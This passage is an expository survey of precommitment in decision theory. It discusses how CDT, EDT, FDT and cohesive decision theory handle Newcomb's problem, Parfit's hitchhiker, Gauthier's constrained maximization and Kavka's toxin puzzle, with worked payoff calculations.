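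Committing to something is also different from predicting it. You can predict that you will take both boxes without having committed to anything. *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015) discusses people who consider giving up smoking or promising lifelong fidelity. They know they will face temptation, so they may not have grounds to predict that they will follow through.

Precommitment doesn't require a change of values. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants money throughout. Someone could prepare for the game by coming to value keeping resolutions at more than $1,000, but CDT would then recommend one-boxing as an ordinary choice.

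*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two ways to think of agents who can bind themselves. They might have extra options, each of which leads straight to the result of some plan, or they might have extra willpower. Only the extra options help followers of CDT. A follower of CDT by definition does what CDT recommends at each moment, so she can't carry out a plan that CDT will later advise against, however strong her will is.

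### What a commitment is worth at different times

Suppose an agent who follows CDT hears about the game on Monday. The predictor examines her on Tuesday and fills the boxes on Wednesday, and she chooses on Friday. Unless she commits, she will take both boxes. The predictor's accuracy is R whether or not she commits.

On Monday, a commitment to one-boxing would influence what the predictor finds, so CDT counts this effect:

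- committing: 1,000,000R
- not committing: 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

The commitment is therefore worth $1,000,000(2R − 1) − $1,000, which is $799,000 at R = 0.9. It is positive whenever R is above 0.5005, which is also the accuracy above which EDT recommends one-boxing. The two theories agree on Monday because committing is then both a cause of the forecast and evidence about it.

| When she commits | Effect on the chance of a full box, at R = 0.9 | Value under CDT |
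|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the examination | Raises it from 10% to 90% | $799,000 |
| Wednesday, after the examination | None | −$1,000 |
| Friday, in front of the boxes | None | −$1,000 |

The deadline for committing is the examination, even if the boxes are filled later. After Tuesday, a commitment only stops her from collecting an extra $1,000. This is true even if the predictor can foresee on Tuesday that she will commit on Wednesday, because CDT treats the forecast as fixed by then.

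If she committed on Monday, CDT also advises her to pay up to $1,000 on Wednesday to get out of the commitment. A good predictor would take into account any way she could get out, so the commitment has to bind her even if she later judges that she should break it.

She may not know whether the examination has happened. If q is the chance that it is still to come, committing has an expected value of q × 1,000,000(2R − 1) − 1,000. At R = 0.9, this is positive when q is above 1/800, so she should commit even if she is 99% sure she is too late.

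Under EDT, the deadline for committing comes later, when the agent sees what is in the boxes. In the standard problem, a follower of EDT takes one box anyway and has no need to commit. But Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, she takes both boxes whatever they contain, so the predictor usually leaves her only $1,000. Meacham notes that she would bind herself to one-boxing before looking. Under EDT, this makes sense even if the predictor has already filled the boxes, because her commitment is evidence that the million is there.

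### The theory a follower of CDT would choose

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent can rewrite her whole decision procedure. Under CDT, she should compare procedures by what adopting each one would cause. The many predictors she may meet fall into two groups.

- Some will examine her after the change. Her new procedure will influence their forecasts, so a procedure that one-boxes gains 1,000,000(2R − 1) − 1,000 with each of them.
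- Others rely on facts from before the change. Her new procedure can't influence their forecasts, so one-boxing loses $1,000 with each of them.

The best procedure for her therefore takes one box if her state after the change influenced the forecast and both boxes if it didn't. People who discuss decision theory online call it "son of CDT". In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a copy made after Wednesday but defects against one made before. If two copies separate on Tuesday and both rewrite themselves on Wednesday, they will still defect against each other and get $1,000 each.

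By CDT's standards, she should not simply adopt FDT. FDT one-boxes in all the cases where son of CDT does, but it also one-boxes if a predictor examined her on Tuesday and worked out what she would become. By the same standards, one-boxing in that case gives up $1,000 for nothing.

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor uses the agent's DNA at birth. Any commitment she makes comes too late to affect the prediction, so CDT advises her against ever committing to one-box.

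Commenters on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) discuss whether this is a flaw in CDT. One, dxu, finds it hardly sane to treat two equally good predictors differently because one made its forecast before the change and the other after. Another, Vladimir Nesov, suggests thinking of a follower of CDT as someone who stops caring about events once she can no longer influence them, and so cares about less and less as time passes. Becoming son of CDT lets her keep the concerns she still has, but it doesn't bring back the ones she has lost. A causal decision theorist would reply that she still cares about the million but knows that she can't affect it.

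A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent who follows it would not want to replace it. CDT is not stable for an agent who expects predictors to examine her and can easily change herself in a way they will detect. It is stable if all the predictors she meets rely on earlier facts. Son of CDT can be stable in both situations, as long as the agent judges further changes by the plan she adopted on Wednesday. If she went back to ordinary CDT after each examination, a good predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty.

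Instability doesn't prove that CDT is wrong about which acts are rational. Carlsmith points out that if a powerful being paid millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring that belief could be worthwhile, but Paris would still be in France. He adds that an argument from self-modification could be stronger if it were limited to changes that pay off in a wide range of cases, or to cases that are fair in some sense. His main objection to CDT is that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. He thinks the argument for this is just as good after the copying as before, so it doesn't depend on commitment. If he is right, son of CDT is also mistaken, because it cooperates only with copies made after the self-modification.

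Meacham takes a similar test from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks the behavior of its own followers among the best available plans. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change their values or stray from the theory, since any sensible theory could fail the test for them. EDT still fails the test in the transparent-boxes case, where a plan to take one box whatever you see has a much higher expected payoff than following EDT.

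### When the agent can't bind herself

Arntzenius and colleagues defend CDT against cases in which it leads to predictable losses. In their main example, which doesn't involve a predictor, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She enjoys each piece, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden.

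Meacham assigns the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a utility of −10. Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't influence which others she takes. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and if she takes finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. She is better off taking this piece in both cases, so under CDT she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

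If Eve could bind herself, she could take the first million pieces and then stop. Merely planning to stop doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will have a good reason to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents in situations like this are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They compare Eve to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others and so should recommend taking piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every other adviser, so Eve has to leave even though none of them has made a mistake.

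The binding has to be extremely reliable in this case. If Eve had just a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to give in infinitely often. Newcomb's problem doesn't require such reliability. Suppose a commitment makes someone 90% likely to take only the opaque box, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The expected payoff is then $900,100, far more than the $1,000 for someone certain to take both boxes.

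Meacham turns this defense into a general rule, the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Although Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, the principle protects EDT more than CDT in Newcomb cases. A follower of EDT who can bind herself does well with transparent boxes. But if the predictor forecasts an agent's choice before she is born, a follower of CDT takes both boxes and probably gets only $1,000 even if she can bind herself, so the principle doesn't excuse this result.

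Meacham also argues that the principle is false. A version of the problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, because she has more options. Her doing well in that version doesn't make CDT's advice any better in the original. He compares this with a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting for him there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival. Such a coin would be useful, but that doesn't mean we can ignore what a theory tells a man without one. Omniscience would be useful too, and we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

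Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues. He is inclined to think that ideally rational agents must be able to bind themselves, and he argued in earlier work that they must also be able to randomize. If a theory of rationality describes only ideal agents, Eve's trouble comes from a defect in Eve. Meacham thinks such a theory should also guide agents who lack these abilities. If he is right, it isn't enough to point out that Eve would do better if she had them.

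Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't protect CDT, because some theories keep Eve in the Garden without binding.

### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Meacham constructs one of these theories himself and calls it cohesive decision theory. It tells you to perform the act to which you would have bound yourself, if you had been able to. He starts with comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies what to do in every decision problem you could face. The value of a strategy s is

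CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where w stands for each way the world might be, iu(w) is the utility you initially gave it, and ic(w : s) is your initial credence in it on the supposition that you will follow s. You then look up what the best strategy says about your present situation, and do that. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory comes in two versions.

The theory lets you act on what you have learned, because a strategy can depend on what you observe, such as carrying an umbrella when the sky is dark and leaving it at home when it is clear. You use your initial credences only to choose between strategies. In the termite letter case, the evidential version compares the strategies of paying and refusing using your credences from before any letter came. It therefore recommends refusing, as FDT does, unlike ordinary EDT.

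The recommendation depends on which credences count as "initial", and Meacham considers three answers. They could be the first credences you ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give so much weight to the opinions you had as a baby. They could be the credences you ought to have if you had no evidence at all, which he finds more attractive. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal person in your situation. Since you may not know what your initial credences were, he also offers a version that averages over what you now think they might have been and uses your current utilities.

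The causal version must also specify when you make the imagined commitment, because its effects depend on the timing. The table compares the theories' recommendations for three predictors, each 90% accurate. The first two scan the agent's brain and model her decision procedure. The agent doesn't know what her genes indicate.

| Basis of the forecast | CDT | Son of CDT, adopted on Wednesday | Causal cohesive theory, binding imagined at birth | Evidential cohesive theory | FDT |
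|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan on Thursday | Both | One | One | One | One |
| Scan on Tuesday | Both | Both | One | One | One |
| DNA at birth | Both | Both | Both | One | Both, unless the predictor used the DNA to model her procedure |

Many people have asked Meacham why you should act on your initial credences when you now know more. He replies that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. If being reasonable just means maximizing expected utility by your current credences, cohesive decision theory is wrong by definition. He thinks we should instead judge a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct.

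By that standard, cohesive decision theory has problems too. Its evidential version one-boxes even when both boxes are transparent. The theory is also a poor guide for people who expect not to follow through. Suppose an alcoholic gives a sober evening at a bar a utility of 5, staying at home 0, and an evening of drinking −20. She thinks that if she goes, there is an 80% chance that she will drink. The expected utility of going is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−20) = −15, so CDT and EDT both recommend staying at home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. She would happily have bound herself to that strategy, but she hasn't, so if she goes she will probably drink.

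### Spohn's argument that causal theorists should one-box

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that CDT recommends one-boxing, because the agent's decision can cause both the prediction and the act. He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it.

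At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that this assumes you will decide at noon, but the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. If you decide by then to drink, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $500. CDT then values deciding tonight to drink at $10,000 − $500 = $9,500, and deciding at noon to drink at −$500.

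For Newcomb's problem, Spohn compares two causal diagrams, the first of which he takes from Eells:

- hidden factor → forecast, and hidden factor → decision → act
- decision → forecast, and decision → act

In the first diagram, a decision to one-box doesn't influence the forecast, and by Eells's tickle defense the act gives no further evidence about the forecast, so you should take both boxes. In the second, the decision is the common cause of the act and the forecast, so deciding to take one box brings about the million. The first diagram has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Spohn contrasts that case with one in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case you are better off not having the desire, and so not smoking.

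All the arrows in these diagrams represent ordinary causes. If you leave the decision out of the second diagram, you have to connect the act and the forecast with an arrow from the act to the forecast. That arrow means only that the two have a common cause, although it looks like backward causation.

The argument works well for the toxin puzzle, because the scientist tells you about the offer before midnight. But in Newcomb's problem, agents often learn about the game only when they are in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that she discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to a belief you have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

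This is a serious weakness. If the agent finds that she was already committed, that is good news about the box, but causal decision theorists deny that good news is a reason to act. If she finds that she wasn't committed, the second diagram doesn't describe her, and the argument gives her no reason to take one box now. The argument also doesn't apply to the DNA predictor, since no decision of hers caused her genes. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also argues for one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the agent's causal model.

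### FDT as one general commitment

You could make a single commitment that covers every predictor you might meet, instead of a separate one for each. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) interprets FDT this way. (LessWrong is an online forum where FDT has many supporters.) Schmied asks readers to commit immediately to always doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the "great commitment" and says that it leads to the same choices as FDT. You can make it without believing that your choice determines past forecasts, or that one-boxing is rational when the time comes, as long as you accept that it is useful to be bound.

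Dweomite, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, had a similar idea in 2021. In Dweomite's story, two firm believers in CDT precommit to one-boxing in case they ever face Newcomb's problem, then extend the commitment to all problems of that kind. They end up with something very like FDT without ever doubting CDT. In reply, dxu pointed out that they would instead end up with son of CDT, which ignores forecasts made before their conversation.

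The same problem affects Schmied's claim that the great commitment is good by definition. Committing on Monday may have been good, but it doesn't follow that it is good on Wednesday to commit to what you would have chosen on Monday. If the predictor examined you on Tuesday, the Wednesday commitment is worth −$1,000 according to CDT. So CDT supports a general commitment that covers forecasts made after it, but not one that also covers forecasts made before it.

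Schmied answers that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has studied anyone's earlier self closely enough to predict whether they would make the great commitment or a close variant. This is plausible, but it makes the agreement with FDT depend on which predictors exist. EDT could support a broader commitment, since committing now can be evidence about forecasts predictors have already made. Schmied describes commitment theory as basically a different framing of updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best before you made your observations. He says he prefers an updateless form of EDT.

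Schwarz doubts that a general commitment to one-boxing is worth making. He imagines a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor works out what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It puts the million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and leaves the box empty if you would take only one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, while committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

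If both predictors are perfect, the commitment gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. It is worth making only if you are more likely to face the first than the second. Schwarz sees no reason to assume you are without more information about the world. One reader replied that people constantly trust those they judge trustworthy, which is like Newcomb's problem, while hardly anyone rewards people for being the kind who would betray them. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday trust may not be a Newcomb problem.

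The reader is probably right about which kind of case is more common. But Schwarz's example shows that whether a commitment is good depends on what the world is like. An agent choosing a general policy, whether by CDT or by FDT, would have to estimate how often she will meet each kind of predictor.

### Whether deciding is enough

Schmied invites readers to make the great commitment on the count of three, which assumes that you can bind yourself just by deciding to. Some agents can do this easily. A computer program, for example, can store a decision and follow it whenever the relevant situation comes up, without recalculating. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before, but they often fail.

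The toxin puzzle suggests a reason to doubt that a decision to drink, made tonight, will last. If you are free to reconsider at noon tomorrow and you reason well, you will see that drinking gains you nothing, and you know this tonight. Spohn avoids the problem by defining being decided as a state in which you refuse to reconsider and don't even think that you might. If you can get into that state, you will drink, but the definition doesn't show that you can.

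A follower of CDT who reconsiders every choice can't bind herself merely by deciding, because on Friday she will calculate again and take both boxes. But under CDT it can be rational for her to stop being someone who reconsiders. Arntzenius and colleagues allow for this, describing an agent who forms a plan and makes herself into someone who will follow it unreflectively. Whether a decision can change her in this way is a question of psychology, not decision theory.

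Philosophers also disagree about what such a person does on Friday. According to Schwarz, she no longer decides anything and carries out her plan like an automaton. Carlsmith accepts that commitment can work this way, but notes that we often think of it differently, since keeping a promise is still a choice. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider. If that is right, the person could still be choosing on Friday, which raises the question of whether her choice is rational.

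On Monday, she can see that a resolution is worth trying without settling any of this. Suppose it gives her only a 1% chance of taking one box on Friday, and the predictor detects this and fills the opaque box with 1% probability. Her expected payoff rises from $1,000 to $10,990. But if the predictor forecasts whichever choice is more likely, a resolution that weak gains her almost nothing, because the predictor will still expect her to take both boxes.

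## Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

A follower of CDT who hears about Newcomb's problem early enough has good reason to become someone who takes one box. It doesn't obviously follow that taking one box is rational when the time comes. Philosophers have debated this inference mostly through cases of trust and threats, in which one person judges another's character and acts on that judgment.

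### Parfit's hitchhiker

The stranded hitchhiker discussed earlier with FDT goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, which he can pay only when they get there. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he wouldn't pay, and he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. The driver can see that he wouldn't pay and leaves him there for the night.

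In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the hitchhiker will die without a ride, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay. Suppose more generally that the driver's accuracy is R, both for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't.

| | Driver reads her correctly | Driver misreads her | Expected loss |
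|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets a ride; loses $1,000 | Dies; loses $1,000,000 | 1,000R + 1,000,000(1 − R) |
| Would not pay | Dies; loses $1,000,000 | Gets a free ride; loses nothing | 1,000,000R |

Payers do better when 1,999,000R exceeds 1,000,000, so the driver's accuracy, R, only has to be above about 50.03%. This is slightly lower than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because payers give up the $1,000 only if they get the ride. At 99% accuracy, the expected loss is $10,990 for payers and $990,000 for non-payers. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the problem matters even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. The driver also has an ordinary motive, which most predictors in this literature lack.

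She is already in town when she decides whether to pay, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives her no further evidence of rescue once she knows she is safe. FDT recommends paying, for the same reason it recommends taking one box.

On all three theories, the hitchhiker should make herself someone who will pay before the driver reads her, if she can. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They also note that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, even though the payoffs match. One possible reason is that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. To keep morality out of it, we assume that the hitchhiker cares only about survival and money.

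The case for paying then depends on the general principle that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The philosopher Mark Vorobej calls this the inheritance principle, because the act is supposed to inherit its rationality from the disposition.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The principle's best-known defender is David Gauthier, who used it in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* to argue that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A straightforward maximizer picks whichever act best serves her preferences, so she defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else.

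Straightforward and constrained maximizers can look alike if they play many times, because a straightforward maximizer may cooperate early on to keep the other player cooperating. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that they differ in the last round when both players know which round is last. A constrained maximizer who expects the other player to cooperate will still cooperate then, even though the other player will have no later chance to reciprocate.

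Gauthier's argument runs as follows.

1. People can partly read each other's dispositions.
2. Those who recognize a straightforward maximizer will refuse to cooperate with her.
3. So a constrained maximizer gets opportunities that a straightforward maximizer misses, and does better overall.
4. So it is rational to become a constrained maximizer.
5. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
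6. So it is rational to cooperate with other constrained maximizers, even though defecting would pay more.

Gauthier called people "translucent" because their dispositions are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. How translucent they are matters for step 3. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, she wrongly trusts him 20% of the time.

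A constrained maximizer then averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3, and a straightforward maximizer averages 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2. If misplaced trust rises to 30%, the averages become 1.25 and 1.3, so straightforward maximizers do better. They also do better if constrained maximizers are rare. With misplaced trust at 20% and constrained maximizers only 10% of the population, constrained maximizers average 0.9 and straightforward maximizers average 1.04.

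Parfit objected that it would be better still for people to seem trustworthy and cheat when cheating benefits them. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to get away with this. Parfit says in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier later gave up this reply and claimed instead that being able to promise sincerely is worth more than occasional successful cheating. Parfit doubts that sincerity has such benefits for someone who could get away with insincerity. But he is willing to assume that people can't deceive each other, because he thinks the argument fails at step 5 anyway.

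### Making yourself irrational

Parfit borrows his first counterexample from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber orders a man to open the safe in the man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one until he does. The police are 15 minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify the robber's car. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He takes it and begs the robber to shoot the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

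It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is crazy. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are rational, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. In response, Parfit changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then gains nothing by beating his children and burning his manuscripts. By the inheritance principle, these acts are still rational, because they result from a state that it was rational to get into.

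A defender of the principle could answer that it covers only dispositions to choose, and that a drugged man isn't choosing in the relevant sense. That answer doesn't apply to Kate, a writer who finds her work rewarding because she wants so strongly for her books to be good. The same desire makes her work until she collapses and becomes depressed. Parfit supposes that happiness is all that counts toward her self-interest, that she would be happier if she worked a little less, and that she would do so only if her desire were much weaker, in which case her work would bore her. She is right to keep the desire, and she acts on it freely, but on some days it leads her to do what is worse for her.

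Gauthier found the fatal threat the hardest example to handle. You share a desert island with one other person, and each of you can read the other's dispositions. He turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and makes you his slave by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill you both. You can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because he would then have no reason to make any. Things get more complicated if he chooses his disposition in anticipation of yours. You make the change and are free. One day he forgets that you have changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless you give him a coconut. You know that he will do it if you refuse.

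Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to you, slavery 10 and death 0, and that the chance of such a lapse is 1%. Becoming a threat-ignorer has an expected value of 99, compared with 10 for remaining a slave, so the change was clearly rational. But now suppose the lapse happens, and you must either hand over a coconut or die. The inheritance principle implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die, so Parfit concludes that the principle is false.

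### Gauthier's retreat

Gauthier at first accepted that you should keep the coconut, writing "We are unmoved", but he later changed his principle. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it, which have different implications for the hitchhiker and the islander.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Hitchhiker in town | Islander facing the fatal threat |
|---|---|---|
| When you acquired it, you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | Supports paying | Supports keeping the coconut |
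| You still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | Supports paying | No support for keeping the coconut |
| You have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now | No support for paying | No support for keeping the coconut |

Parfit's example counts against the middle version, although that version seems at first to give the results Gauthier wants. The hitchhiker is alive because she was a payer, while the islander is about to die because he ignores threats. But the islander would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, so the disposition has done him more good than harm overall. The middle version therefore implies that he should die rather than give up a coconut, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach and he could be free within the hour.

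To avoid this, Gauthier can move to the last version, which he seemed to accept when he discussed the robbery. But then he loses his defense of keeping agreements. Trustworthiness helps you while you are negotiating an agreement. When you have to keep your side of it, the disposition only costs you money, unless you are negotiating another agreement at the time. If you can break a promise quickly and in secret, the best disposition at that moment is a self-interested one.

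The fatal threat is a strong objection to the inheritance principle as a general rule, but the islander has to act on his disposition only if it fails to prevent a threat, whereas the hitchhiker has to act on hers only if it succeeds in getting her a ride. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, makes the related point that the difficult cases for constrained maximizers arise only when someone misreads someone else. Gauthier could therefore say that it is rational to give what is owed for a benefit your disposition brought you. Paying the driver would qualify, but the coconut is not owed for having survived an earlier threat. This narrower principle fits both cases, but a hitchhiker who is already safe in town can still ask why she should pay for something she has already received.

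In another argument, which he developed for nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claimed that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. If the acts were necessary for the policy to succeed, and the policy was good for you, the acts couldn't be bad for you.

Supporters of FDT would say that this is the hitchhiker's situation. If the driver never makes a mistake, nobody gets a ride without paying, so paying is necessary in the sense that matters to them. A causal decision theorist would call paying a side effect, because the ride has already happened and doesn't causally depend on the payment. The two sides therefore disagree about dispositions because they disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

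Gauthier originally also argued that if you follow the ordinary theory of self-interest, you should replace it with his. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested a short reply. The two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what you should believe according to it. Dean answers that the two theories imply the same choices whenever your surroundings are fixed, and that you could choose your disposition in such a setting, before dealing with anyone. The ordinary theory could then be right about that choice even if Gauthier's is right overall. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that Gauthier's theory is true. Parfit points out that if a demon rewarded you for believing that only people named Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, the belief would still be false.

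### MacIntosh's objection

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that even if the inheritance principle is true, it doesn't support cooperation. In the hitchhiker's case, his argument would go like this:

1. In the desert, the best disposition to have is that of a payer.
2. Once the driver has taken her to town, the best disposition to have is that of someone who keeps the money.
3. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is rational to acquire, then in town she should acquire the second one and act on it.
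4. So the principle tells her to keep the money, or at best gives her contradictory advice.

Gauthier could reply that the disposition has to be permanent, because the driver won't trust a temporary one. MacIntosh grants that it may be rational in the desert to want a permanent disposition. But once she has been rescued, the reasoning that favored acquiring the disposition favors dropping it. If she pays only because she can't drop it, the disposition explains why she pays but doesn't make paying rational.

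Dean finds this line of objection perverse. If a policy is the best one for a certain situation, and that situation arises just as expected, the agent has overlooked nothing, so it is odd to say that the policy has become the wrong one. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, answers that before an attack, a policy of retaliation might prevent it or might lead to pointless destruction, but after the attack, only the destruction is still possible. The agent foresaw this situation, but the policy's remaining effects are different. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether to judge the policy by all its effects or only by those still to come.

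### The toxin puzzle

The driver gives the hitchhiker a ride because she expects payment. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn used in his defense of one-boxing, the reward is for the intention alone. In Kavka's original 1983 version, a billionaire offers you $1 million for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day. The money reaches your account hours before it is time to drink. The rules exclude tricks such as placing a side bet or hiring a hypnotist.

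Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calculates the value of intending to drink the toxin when the billionaire relies on an imperfect lie detector. In his example, being ill is as bad as losing $100,000, and the detector correctly identifies 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. Wapner assumes that anyone who intends to drink the toxin will do so.

| | Tell the truth about your intention | Lie about it |
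|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Intend not to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The first figure is 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000. If the detector were equally accurate for truths and lies, intending to drink would be the better option at any accuracy above 55%. But Wapner concludes that a rational person can't choose that option, because they know tonight that they will have no reason to drink tomorrow and a good reason not to. Kavka held that nobody can intend an act while knowing this about it.

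He compared intentions to beliefs. Someone could offer you a million dollars to believe that it is raining, but the offer is no evidence of rain. In the same way, he wrote, "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action". In Wapner's example, a rational person can do no better than lie and hope for the best, which is worth $200,000. Someone who wrongly thought that drinking tomorrow would cause the payment could easily form the intention and would probably become rich.

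Gauthier argued that the rational act tomorrow is the best one compatible with the commitment you made tonight, so you will have a reason to drink. Even if you drink, you will be better off than if you had never made the commitment, since $1 million is worth much more to you than avoiding a day of illness. However, you could also keep the money without drinking, and Gauthier has to explain why a commitment that has already earned you the money should rule this out.

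Wapner compares the toxin puzzle to a golf swing. Following through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but golfers who don't intend to follow through can't hit the ball properly. This fits Kavka's claim that the intention depends on what you expect to do, but it doesn't show that following through is worthwhile when it hurts. Wapner knows of no experiment that has tested whether people think they must drink the toxin to have a real intention, although existing lie detectors would be accurate enough to try.

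Kavka came to the puzzle from nuclear deterrence. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliating would cause enormous harm and do no good. MacIntosh separates whether the country can rationally form this intention from whether it can rationally act on it. Philosophers have combined the answers in different ways.

| | Rational to form the intention? | Rational to retaliate? |
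|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes |
| Vorobej | No | No |
| Lewis and Parfit | Yes | No |
| MacIntosh | Yes, by changing what you want | Yes, given what you then want |

Gauthier and Vorobej both think that the intention to retaliate and the act of retaliating must be rational or irrational together. Gauthier infers from the benefits of the intention that retaliating is rational, while Vorobej infers from the harm of retaliating that the intention is irrational. Lewis and Parfit think that one can be rational when the other is not.

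The toxin puzzle also shows that intending to do something is different from going to do it. If at midnight you sincerely intend to drink the toxin, and later you unexpectedly change your mind, you keep the million and stay healthy. Similarly, a driver who reads only current intentions could give a ride to a hitchhiker who won't pay. But if she forecasts what the hitchhiker will do in town, a sincere intention that won't last won't get him a ride.

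### Resolute choice

McClennen also thinks it can be rational to cooperate or to pay, but he explains this without a mechanism that forces the agent to act. He contrasts two ways to handle a series of choices. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will prefer later and reject any plan they wouldn't carry out. Resolute choosers compare complete plans at the start, adopt the best one and follow it, even if deviating would later give them a better outcome.

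A sophisticated hitchhiker sees that she wouldn't pay in town, so she can't count on the plan of taking the ride and paying. If the driver never makes a mistake, a way to bind herself to paying is worth up to $999,000 to her. A resolute hitchhiker doesn't need to bind herself, because she adopts the plan of paying and the driver sees this. The whole trip costs her $1,000.

Unlike someone who has bound herself, the resolute hitchhiker could still keep the money when she gets to town. She pays because paying is part of her plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of this as a "cooperative arrangement" between the agent's present self and her future selves. It considers the main difficulty psychological, since it isn't clear that people can stick to a plan in this way. A sophisticated chooser avoids this difficulty because she never relies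 on a future self to act against that self's interests.

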